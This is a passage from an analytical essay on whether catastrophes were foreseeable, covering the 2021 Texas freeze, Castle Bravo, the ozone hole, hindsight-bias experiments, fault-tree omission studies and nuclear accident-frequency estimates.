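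It happened again ten years later. For more than two days in the week of 14 February 2021, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was out of action, nearly half of that winter's highest demand. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) records that the grid's operator cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand in response, the largest deliberate cut in American history. More than 200 people died, and American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021) reports that more than 4.5 million lost power, some for four days.

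Cold weather had also put American grids at risk in 2014 and 2018, which made 2021 the fourth such event in a decade. "We can't think about these as black swan events anymore," an executive at an energy trade association told Utility Dive (2021). (A black swan is a rare event that nobody expected.)

After 2011 regulators knew the hazard, the cause and the remedy, but no federal standard required owners to follow their advice. Insulation and heaters cost money upfront and earn it back only in a severe freeze, so many owners did without. Following the advice might not have been enough, because more than half of the generating units that the 2021 freeze affected burned gas, and many of those had trouble getting fuel, which a power station can't fix by insulating its own pipes. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021) stressed the need for stronger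 rules.

This is the clearest example in the set of an unaddressed pathway, although nobody seems to have expected so many plants to fail at once.

### The lithium that was supposed to do nothing

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 or 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020), or 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) calls the test the greatest single radiological disaster in American history.

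Bravo was the first American test of a solid fusion fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which captures a neutron and splits into helium and tritium:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

Tritium fuses readily with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The other 60% was lithium-7, and the designers expected it to do nothing. But a fast enough neutron breaks up lithium-7 as well:

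⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

Most of the lithium therefore produced tritium that nobody had expected, and each of these reactions also released a neutron that could cause another reaction.

J. Carson Mark, who headed theoretical design at Los Alamos, had speculated that the yield might be as much as 20% higher than calculated, according to the hobbyists' site Sonicbomb. That would have been about 7 megatons. So at least one person had allowed for error in the model, but far too little to cover a reaction the model left out.

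Nobody seems to have written down beforehand that lithium-7 could increase the yield, though a memo that is still secret may exist. Fallout, however, was a familiar hazard. The test's planners had relied on forecasts that high winds would blow it away, according to The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon*. A much larger danger zone, with the nearby islands evacuated, would have protected people from a bigger explosion whatever its cause.

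### The hole in the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Scientists modelled this as reactions between gases. They expected the greatest losses high above the tropics, as Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey later recalled in an article that Red Flag quotes.

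Their models were right about those reactions. Solomon (1999) reviewed measurements showing that CFCs had destroyed about 10% of the ozone near an altitude of 40 kilometres, much as predicted. But most ozone lies lower down. In May 1985, Shanklin, Joseph Farman and Brian Gardiner reported that the total amount of ozone above their station at Halley Bay in Antarctica in early spring had fallen by almost 50% in ten years, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*.

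The cause turned out to be chemical reactions on clouds. In winter the air high above Antarctica can cool below −80°C, cold enough for thin clouds to form even though the air is very dry. On the cloud particles, chlorine compounds that don't react with ozone change into forms that destroy it when sunlight returns in spring. Few people had studied such reactions in the stratosphere, and the hole "caught the entire research community off guard", according to *Discovering the Cause of the Ozone Hole*, a history by NOAA, the American agency for ocean and atmospheric research.

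Even so, governments already knew the remedy. Chlorine from CFCs causes both the ozone loss at 40 kilometres and the hole over Antarctica, so cutting CFCs reduces both. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 because of the models that left out the clouds. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, and by 2000 it and its amendments had phased out CFCs, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole* (2010). Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014), in *The Antarctic ozone hole*, judge the response fast but the recovery slow.

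The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, long before anyone worried about CFCs, so it could find the ozone hole without anyone having imagined it first.

### The eight cases together

| Case | Who had described the pathway | Level of description | Probability they gave | What people did beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Aviation analysts, military planners, a government lawyer | Terrorists crash an airliner into a building | No number, but "an option of last resort" | Left cockpit doors and crew training as they were |
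| Financial crisis of 2008 | Bank analysts for the mortgage losses, Raghuram Rajan for the panic between banks | House prices fall and mortgage bonds fail; banks stop lending to each other | 5% for Lehman's worst scenario, no number for a panic | Banks went on buying; regulators left their powers unused |
| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO's civil engineers | A tsunami of up to 15.7 metres floods the site | Less than once in 100,000 years for 10 metres at unit 4 | Managers asked for another study |
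| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | FEMA, Louisiana and the Army Corps of Engineers | A Category 3 hurricane floods New Orleans | Once in 200–300 years for a storm at the levees' design limit | Drafted part of a plan but arranged no buses |
| COVID-19, 2020 | American and British health planners | An influenza pandemic | No number in the American exercise | Identified the gaps but did not fill them |
| Texas freeze, 2021 | FERC and NERC | Cold stops power plants | No number, but three similar events since 2011 | Gave advice that owners could ignore |
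| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Nobody, as far as the record goes | Fallout from a bomb of 5 to 7 megatons | None | Prepared for the smaller bomb |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Nobody for the cloud reactions, Molina and Rowland for CFCs | Gradual loss of ozone, mostly at high altitude | None | Some governments restricted CFCs |

In six of the eight cases, someone had described the main pathway in enough detail to justify a precaution that would have helped. That share is not a reliable estimate for catastrophes in general, because the cases were not chosen at random. The attacks, the financial crisis and Fukushima are included because people cite them as surprises, Katrina, COVID-19 and Texas because they are known for their warnings, and Castle Bravo and the ozone hole because the experts missed something. A different selection could produce almost any ratio. Even if the eight were a random sample, the 95%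 confidence interval for the true share would run from about 35% to 97%. Collections of famous disasters are also biased, since people study the ones that nobody prevented.

No systematic count of such cases seems to exist. To make one, researchers would have to take every disaster above a certain size from a register, whether or not anyone had predicted it, and search for descriptions written beforehand. They would first have to decide how specific a description must be to count, or they could not say whether Katrina was described beforehand.

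Some of these catastrophes came from pathways that someone had already described, but in other cases experts had not recorded the right mechanism. Numerical probabilities existed only for the financial crisis, Fukushima and Katrina.

Castle Bravo and the ozone hole both came from people changing something whose science was young. Castle Bravo used a fuel the United States had never tested, and the ozone hole formed in an atmosphere whose cloud chemistry hardly anyone had studied. Hurricanes, freezes and bank panics, by contrast, were old hazards with long records. Someone who expects AI to fail in a way nobody has described could fairly reply that AI, whose science is also young, is more like the first two cases. But two cases are weak evidence, and in both, people had already described the general harm, radioactive fallout or ozone loss, well enough to protect against it without knowing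 the mechanism.

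## How hindsight and selection shape inquiry verdicts

Investigators found most of the warnings in these cases after the disaster, when they already knew what to search for. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Inquiries are especially prone to it because governments rarely set one up until something has gone wrong.

### Experiments with known outcomes

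In the classic experiments, which date from 1975, Israeli students read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know (Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper). One passage covered the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. It mentioned facts that favoured each side, and the students then gave probabilities for four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

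One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, so three of these groups received false information. Students who read that the British had won gave that outcome a 57% probability, compared with 34% in the group told no outcome. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 38% and 21%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

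Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they believed the British had won and 4.3 if they knew no outcome. An investigator who reads a memo after a disaster may misjudge its importance in the same way.

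Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. He asked others to guess what students who had not been told the outcome had answered, which is close to what an inquiry does when it asks what officials could have known. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

Fischhoff calculated that learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. That would turn the 5% that Lehman's analysts gave their "meltdown" scenario into a little under 10%. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, but even the largest increase he found, a factor of 3.5, would raise 5% only to about 16%. A bias of this size can make a remote danger look like a moderate one, but not like a near certainty. The bias may be larger for real disasters. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) cites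 research in which it grew with the severity of the harm.

### The drawbridge in Duluth

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether hindsight changes what people think someone should have done. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

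Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The rest heard it at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. In the first group, 24% (6 of 25) wanted to hire the operator, but 57% of the second (29 of 51) thought the city should have done so.

A civil engineer's memorandum described the flood in both versions, so the threat was already on record. The students disagreed only about whether the city could reasonably discount it. Inquiries into Fukushima and the 2001 attacks had to make the same sort of judgement.

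The experiment does not prove that the jurors were wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate the chance of events that have not happened yet, a "foresight bias". They also accept that a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame. In this case the planners' answer looks better, because a witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years and had never risen as high as the new bridge.

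Half of the jurors also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. This made almost no difference. Of the jurors who were warned, 56.0% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of the others. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, concludes that such warnings have no discernible effect, though reconstructing how things looked at the time might help.

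Some evidence suggests that people can adjust for hindsight. When Conklin gave the warning before people read about a case, their average estimate of how likely the harm had been was 41.9%, compared with 56.0% without a warning. But all 132 participants knew the outcome, so it is unclear whether the warning corrected their estimates by the right amount. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome gave it a probability of 58.9%, then lowered this to 49.2% when asked to judge as if they didn't know it.

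The 9/11 Commission opened its chapter on foresight by acknowledging "the benefit and the handicap of hindsight". Judging by most of this evidence, the acknowledgement probably did little to protect the commissioners from hindsight bias.

### Judges, professionals and replications

Hindsight can bias even experienced professionals, but the effect seems to vary. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case and told only some of them the outcome. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, those who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find the defendant negligent. In other experiments, judges were able to ignore the outcome when deciding whether police had good enough grounds for a search.

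Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability*, analysed the answers of 633 insolvency professionals, few of them judges, who read about a new chief executive's risky plan to save a company. Those not told the outcome put the chance of bankruptcy at 48.5%, and those told that the company had failed put it at 52.1%. The two groups differed much more in their opinion of the plan itself, by 1.4 points on an 11-point scale. If investigators behave similarly, their estimates of how likely a disaster was may be more reliable than their criticism of the people who let it happen.

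*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004), the most recent large meta-analysis, combined 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), called the overall effect small.

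Replications of Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students tried to ignore the outcome, have given conflicting results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its result is worded so similarly that it may be the same study. Hindsight bias is probably real, but it is not strong or consistent enough to justify dismissing an inquiry's findings.

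### Blame and excuse

Hindsight has sometimes led courts badly wrong. In 1931 a New Jersey court penalised the executors of an estate for not selling its shares before the crash of 1929. The judge said it was common knowledge at the time that "a crash was almost sure to occur". That is hard to believe, since people were still buying shares.

The way an inquiry presents an event may add to hindsight bias. Conklin describes a 2006 study in which computer-animated reconstructions of an accident produced more than twice as much hindsight bias as text and a diagram. A commission that turns thousands of documents into one clear narrative may have a similar effect on its readers. Strohmaier and colleagues note that events seem more foreseeable when their causes are easy to follow.

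Officials, by contrast, are under pressure to understate how foreseeable a disaster was. TEPCO had reason to fear lawsuits, and Ben Bernanke, who said regulators could not have anticipated the financial crisis, had led the Federal Reserve during it. Such people may still be sincere. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, even though their memories of what they had expected shifted towards what happened.

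When an inquiry finds clear warnings and an official insists that nobody could have imagined the event, hindsight may have distorted both accounts. Taking the midpoint between them would not correct the error, because there is no reason to think the two distortions are equal.

### Signals and noise

The best-known argument against harsh verdicts comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of the Japanese attack of December 1941. She called information that points to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory information around it noise. Before the event, she wrote, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Investigators can pick it out afterwards because they know which disaster it pointed to.

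American officials in 1941 had excellent intelligence that Japan was about to attack somewhere and thought South-East Asia was the most likely target. Some intercepted messages suggested that Japan was studying Hawaii. Those messages stand out today, but officials at the time also had good reasons to look elsewhere.

Wohlstetter wanted governments to "accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it", and to make plans that would work without certainty. She did not conclude that better analysis would solve the problem, and her advice is an argument for defences that don't depend on a timely warning.

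Richard Posner, a federal judge, applied similar reasoning to the 2001 attacks. He was not a member of the 9/11 Commission, but he called his 2004 review of its report "a dissent" and expanded it into a book. *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a 2008 review of his work, sets out three limits that he thought no reorganisation could remove:

- Agencies lack information, because enemies choose the time, place and means of attack, and a country can't be strong everywhere.
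- The information they have is scattered, and agencies have both bad and good reasons for not sharing it.
- Any large body of information fits many interpretations. Analysts find it hard to organise their work around something that has never happened, such as the use of airliners as missiles.

Posner also thought the incentives worked against anyone who raised the alarm. An analyst who goes along with a mistaken consensus shares the blame with everyone else, but one who dissents and is wrong is blamed alone. Each false alarm also makes people less attentive to the next warning.

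The commission wanted a single director to oversee American intelligence. Posner objected that this would create one big consensus, and compared it to central planning of an economy, in which the planner can never gather all the knowledge spread among other people. He preferred to have several agencies look at the same information and compete to explain it.

He argues convincingly that a particular plot is hard to detect. His argument is weaker as a defence of the government's whole record, because locking cockpit doors does not require knowing the date of an attack. His point about being strong everywhere still applies to the doors, though, since al Qaeda could have attacked trains or shopping malls instead.

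### What earlier documents can settle

Documents written before the event, such as TEPCO's 2008 calculation, can't contain hindsight, but investigators choose which ones to quote after they know what happened. Such documents are therefore better evidence that someone had imagined the event than that someone should have acted. To judge whether someone should have acted, one would also need to see the equally alarming and equally well-supported forecasts that came to nothing. Those other forecasts matter a great deal for the informants' reports about crashing planes into buildings, which were a few among very many. They matter much less for Fukushima, where TEPCO had only a handful of tsunami estimates, or for Lehman, whose analysts put five scenarios in their table. The FAA's 1999 paper is more like these two cases, because it discussed only a few main hijacking scenarios, and its analysts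 had already singled out the relevant one when they called it unlikely.

A more basic objection to treating all hindsight as error comes from Hedden, who argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that learning an outcome can rationally raise one's estimate of how probable it was on the evidence available beforehand. People can't be certain they weighed that evidence correctly, and if the event then happens, they are more likely to have underestimated its probability than overestimated it.

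Suppose an investigator reads a dam's safety file and thinks it equally likely that the evidence supported a 2% or a 20% chance of a flood, for an average of 11%. A flood is ten times as likely under the 20% reading, so after learning that one occurred, the investigator should give that reading a probability of about 91%, which raises the average to about 18%. But if the investigator had good reason to be 99% sure of the 2% figure, the flood raises the average only from 2.2% to 3.7%. How much one flood should count against the engineers therefore depends on how much independent reason there was to trust them.

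*Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) gives another reason to use the outcome, which applies when people who were better informed are now unwilling to reveal what they knew. TEPCO is a good example, since it told its regulator about the 2008 calculation only four days before the earthquake. An outsider who saw the flood and suspected the company had known of the danger would have been right.

Sanchirico still thinks it irrational for people to let the outcome change their account of what they themselves would have thought. Kevin Dorst disagrees in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*. He argues that people are unsure what probability they originally gave an event, and that if they trust their own judgement, learning that the event happened is evidence that they gave it a higher probability. A commenter objected that the earlier probability is fixed, but that doesn't refute Dorst, because people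 can be unsure about a fixed quantity.

These arguments probably can't excuse everything in Fischhoff's results. When his students guessed what other students had answered, both groups had read the same passage, so the others had no extra knowledge to infer. Fischhoff also recognised in 1975 that some updating could be legitimate. Gerken points out in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, a reply to Hedden, that empirical researchers often recognise the principles behind Hedden's argument. Some of the bias may be a by-product of learning. According to *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a 2023 study found that people who showed the bias also became better at estimating new cases.

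### Disasters that did not happen

All eight cases compared earlier are disasters. Commissions seldom investigate a hazard that people foresaw and prevented, so planners' successes are mostly missing from the record. This selection effect makes planners look worse than they are, even if every verdict is fair.

Al Qaeda and its associates planned several attacks for the turn of the millennium. In December 1999 Jordanian police arrested a group that meant to attack a hotel in Amman and sites popular with tourists. On 14 December American customs inspectors in Port Angeles, Washington, stopped Ahmed Ressam as he drove off a ferry from Canada with explosives in his car. He intended to bomb Los Angeles airport. Far fewer people remember these plots than remember the attacks of 2001, and the 9/11 Commission found that the nation relaxed once the alerts ended.

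The arrests in Jordan are good evidence that intelligence work can succeed. Ressam's arrest is weaker evidence, because the inspectors who prevented his attack had not foreseen it. They became suspicious because he seemed nervous, and at first they took the explosives for drugs.

The Y2K computer problem is harder to classify. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate pensions, interest or maintenance dates. Governments and companies spent years on repairs, usually estimated to have cost hundreds of billions of dollars. On 1 January 2000, very little went seriously wrong.

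Many engineers credit the repairs made beforehand for how few problems the Y2K bug caused. Sceptics reply that countries such as Italy and Russia had done much less and also had few problems, so the danger must have been exaggerated. Defenders answer that those countries relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from corrections that suppliers had already made for other customers.

The sceptics' comparison is strong evidence against the forecasts of widespread blackouts and economic collapse, but weaker evidence about a bank or pension office that depended on decades-old programs. Engineers found faults when they set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems, so some of the repairs were necessary, but that doesn't show that the faults would have added up to a catastrophe. Y2K was probably partly a disaster that people foresaw and prevented, and partly a false alarm.

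An estimate of what share of disasters came as a surprise can leave out the hazards that planners foresaw and stopped, because those never became disasters. But famous disasters alone can't show that planners are bad at foreseeing hazards, because that also depends on how many they foresaw and stopped.

### A fairer test of foresight

A sound test would start from predictions that people recorded before the event, with probabilities if possible, because later memories of a prediction are unreliable. In early 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely certain results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. When the same people tried to recall their answers up to six months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A complete record would also include the forecasts that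 failed, which Y2K's critics and defenders both need.

Researchers would have to decide how specifically to describe a harm before looking at the outcomes. The German judges showed hindsight bias when asked whether the specific harm that occurred was foreseeable, but no significant bias when asked whether some harm was foreseeable. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect the general question was too vague, because judges who knew the outcome would naturally have that harm in mind.

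Keeping the outcome from some reviewers would help. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave doctors one of three versions of a real psychiatric case, ending in suicide, homicide or no incident. No one could hide what happened at Fukushima, but researchers could anonymize less famous safety files and mix them with files on hazards that never caused an accident.

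A fair count would include near misses along with disasters. In January 2000 al Qaeda tried to attack the destroyer USS *The Sullivans* in the port of Aden, but the attackers had loaded so many explosives into their boat that it sank. The Americans learned of the attempt only after al Qaeda used the same method in the same port that October to attack the USS *Cole*, killing 17 sailors.

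## What lists of hazards leave out: experiments and reactor accident counts

Finding out whether most of a risk is unlisted requires estimating how much of it belongs in the catch-all entry of a hazard list. Psychologists have tested how well people make this estimate. Nuclear engineers have published accident frequencies based on long lists of possible failures, which anyone can compare with the accidents that happened.

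### Why a car won't start

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from a failure, in this case a car that would not start, and branches into its possible causes. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same researchers, one group saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. All the students read that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities", then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

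| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other problems", if consistent with the full tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

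Removing a cause from a diagram does not change how often it makes cars break down. The students with the full tree put 46.8% on the starting system, ignition, mischief and the catch-all together, so those with the first pruned tree should have put about 46.8% on the catch-all. They put 14.0% there and gave the rest to the three causes still shown. Only about a sixth of the probability that belonged to the missing causes went to the catch-all. In the group with the second pruned tree, a little over a quarter did.

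In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. So leaving items off a list can make the whole risk look smaller, as well as the part left out.

Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, did better but still underestimated the catch-all. They gave it 21.5%, when consistency with the full tree required 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them "almost as insensitive" to the omissions as lay people. That seems harsh, because the mechanics made about 41% of the adjustment they should have, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. There were only 29 mechanics, so some of the difference may be chance. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

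Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo repeated the experiment in 1988 with managers in the hospitality industry and found the same bias. It shrank when the managers added their own causes to the tree before estimating. Anyone compiling a hazard list can easily do the same, but this can only recover causes that someone in the group already knows.

### Why people neglect the catch-all

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of causes that aren't listed, which psychologists call an *availability* bias. They may think of a cause but be unsure where it belongs. For example, they could count a loose cable between the battery and the starter as a battery problem once the "starting system" branch is removed. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

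Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree, and separately watched people think up causes and sort them into branches. Availability was the main cause of the bias and ambiguity added to it, but credibility explained none of it. If people had merely been trusting the tree, a warning that it was incomplete might have removed the bias, but the students in 1978 had received such a warning and it evidently did not do enough.

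*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers another explanation, that people first give every category an equal share and then adjust too little. The catch-all starts at 14% with seven categories and at 25% with four. The same habit would have misled the students with the full tree, because splitting the causes into more named branches would have inflated the total they gave to those branches. Knowing the subject reduced the effect, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

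If this is even partly right, 46.8% was not necessarily correct. It came from other students' estimates, not from garage records. The experiment shows that the groups' estimates conflicted, and the truth may well lie between them.

The experiment also concerned causes that every mechanic knows, such as ignition trouble, which the diagram left out. In the terms used for the dam, the experimenters studied pathways unlisted by the planners. The results are a good reason to raise one's estimate for the catch-all after reading someone else's list. But they don't show how far to raise it, because that depends on how many branches are missing, which nobody knows outside a laboratory.

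### How engineers calculate the frequency of a meltdown

Nuclear engineers use fault trees in *probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates how often a reactor will have an accident. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the *initiating events* that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each occurs.
2. For each one, work out which safety systems would have to respond, and list the combinations of successes and failures that could follow. Each combination is a sequence.
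3. Use fault trees to estimate each system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and operators.
4. Multiply the numbers along each sequence, and add up the sequences that end with damage to the reactor core.

In symbols, the core-damage frequency is

*F* = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*p*ₙ

where *f* is the yearly frequency of an initiating event and *p* is the chance that the safety systems then fail to protect the core. If a plant loses outside power once in 10 years and its backup fails one time in 1,000, that contributes one accident in 10,000 years. If a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that adds one in 100,000. Engineers express the total per *reactor-year*, meaning one reactor running for one year.

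A sequence that nobody has listed adds nothing to the sum. Unless the analysts put in an allowance by hand, they in effect give the catch-all a probability of zero, which is worse than the students' estimates.

Engineers respond by making the lists very long. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes the assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, where one of the researchers works. The assessment covers more than 200 initiating events, including 26 for earthquakes, three for aircraft crashes and one for a solar storm, and its documentation fills more than 10,000 pages. The researchers still acknowledge that no one can prove such a list complete.

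### Failures with a common cause

The multiplication in the fourth step is reliable only if the failures are independent or the analysts have accounted for any connection between them. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If a fire disabled all three subsystems once in 10,000 years, a catastrophic failure would be about a hundred times more likely than the multiplication suggests, and adding a fourth subsystem in the same room would hardly help.

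Such a fire happened at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. It damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

Raju makes the same point with the 13 backup diesel generators at Fukushima. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami knocked out 12 at once. CDO ratings had gone wrong in much the same way, by underestimating how likely mortgages were to default together.

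Modern analysts know about this problem. The Leibstadt assessment includes 350 groups of components that could fail from a common cause, so Raju's calculation oversimplifies current practice. But analysts can include only the common causes they have thought of, and they must estimate how often each one occurs. For the largest earthquakes and tsunamis, those estimates are little better than guesses.

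### Counting damaged cores

By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight that suffered core damage in that time:

- Saint-Laurent A-1 in France (1969)
- Three Mile Island 2 in Pennsylvania (1979)
- Saint-Laurent A-2 (1980)
- Chernobyl 4 in Ukraine (1986)
- Greifswald 5 in East Germany (1989)
- Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3 (2011)

That is one per 1,906 reactor-years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants risk assessments to show less than one per 10,000. The companies hoping to sell reactors to India gave far lower figures: about one per 1.4 million for Areva's EPR and one per 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. India's state nuclear company gave one per 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

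Raju's test of these figures starts by treating every possible accident frequency *λ* as equally plausible. After *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years, the probability density for *λ* becomes

*T*(*λT*)ⁿ*e*^(−*λT*) / *n*!

The probability that the true frequency is as low as Areva's figure is then about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Raju warns against taking that number literally, but the conflict with Areva's figure is clear without it. At Areva's rate, one would expect 0.01 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, and there were several.

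The case against the NRC's target is much weaker, because it depends on how one counts accidents. Wheatley and colleagues count five damaged cores, leaving out Greifswald and both accidents at Saint-Laurent. They mention a common definition that requires at least 1% of the core to melt, and the 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent melted 50 kilograms of fuel. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, or about four melts. They complain that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of nuclear accidents, so they had to use data from The Guardian and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool.

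The last column of this table gives the chance of seeing at least that many accidents in 15,247 reactor-years if the true rate were one in 10,000 and the accidents were independent.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident | Chance at a true rate of one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, every reactor | 8 | 1,906 | 0.02% |
| Raju, Fukushima once | 6 | 2,541 | 0.5% |
| Wheatley and colleagues, every reactor | 5 | about 3,000 | 2% |
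| Rose and Sweeting | about 4 | 3,704 | 7% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, once each | 3 | 5,082 | 20% |

Raju considers it incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, because each of the three reactors contributes its own years of operation to the total. Counting three accidents is right for calculating a rate per reactor but wrong for testing a forecast, because the test assumes independent accidents and one tsunami caused all three. The record based on the shortest list of accidents is quite compatible with the NRC's target but not with Areva's figure, since the chance of even three accidents at that rate is about one in 5 million.

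### The reply that newer reactors are safer

Areva and Westinghouse were selling new designs and never claimed that these figures described Chernobyl. This is a good reply, and Raju's answer is less convincing than the rest of the paper. In a second model, Raju lets the accident rate fall steadily as the industry gains experience, and Areva's figure still has a probability of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. But the model allows safety to improve by a factor of 50 at most. If it had improved by that much, and the average over the whole period matched Raju's count, the current rate would be about one in 24,000. The model's assumptions therefore made a rate of one in 1.4 million almost impossible from the start. A new design can also differ from an old one in ways that a gradual trend does not capture.

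Experience can't confirm the companies' figures either. The world has a little over 400 reactors, which would take about 3,500 years to accumulate 1.4 million reactor-years. Until then, the only support for such a figure is the risk assessment behind it, which is reliable only if the hazards missing from its list would together cause no more than about one accident in a million reactor-years.

A short record without accidents does not show that reactors are safe. India's prime minister called his country's safety record "impeccable" in 2011, and by the time of Raju's paper that record covered 394 reactor-years. At the world average of one accident per 1,906 reactor-years, the chance of having no accidents over that period was 81%.

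Raju also argues that the suppliers don't believe their own numbers. They refused to accept even limited liability for accidents in India, although insurance against the maximum payout would cost only 2,500 rupees (about $40) per reactor per year if the Kudankulam figure were right. The refusal is some evidence for Raju's claim, but Raju mentions that a company might also refuse because it expects a future government to ignore the limit after a disaster.

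### Learning from near misses

Four or eight accidents are too few to show whether reactors have become safer. Rose and Sweeting looked for a learning effect and found little or none, depending on the database. Wheatley and colleagues enlarged the sample by including *precursors*, events that would have damaged the core if something else had also gone wrong.

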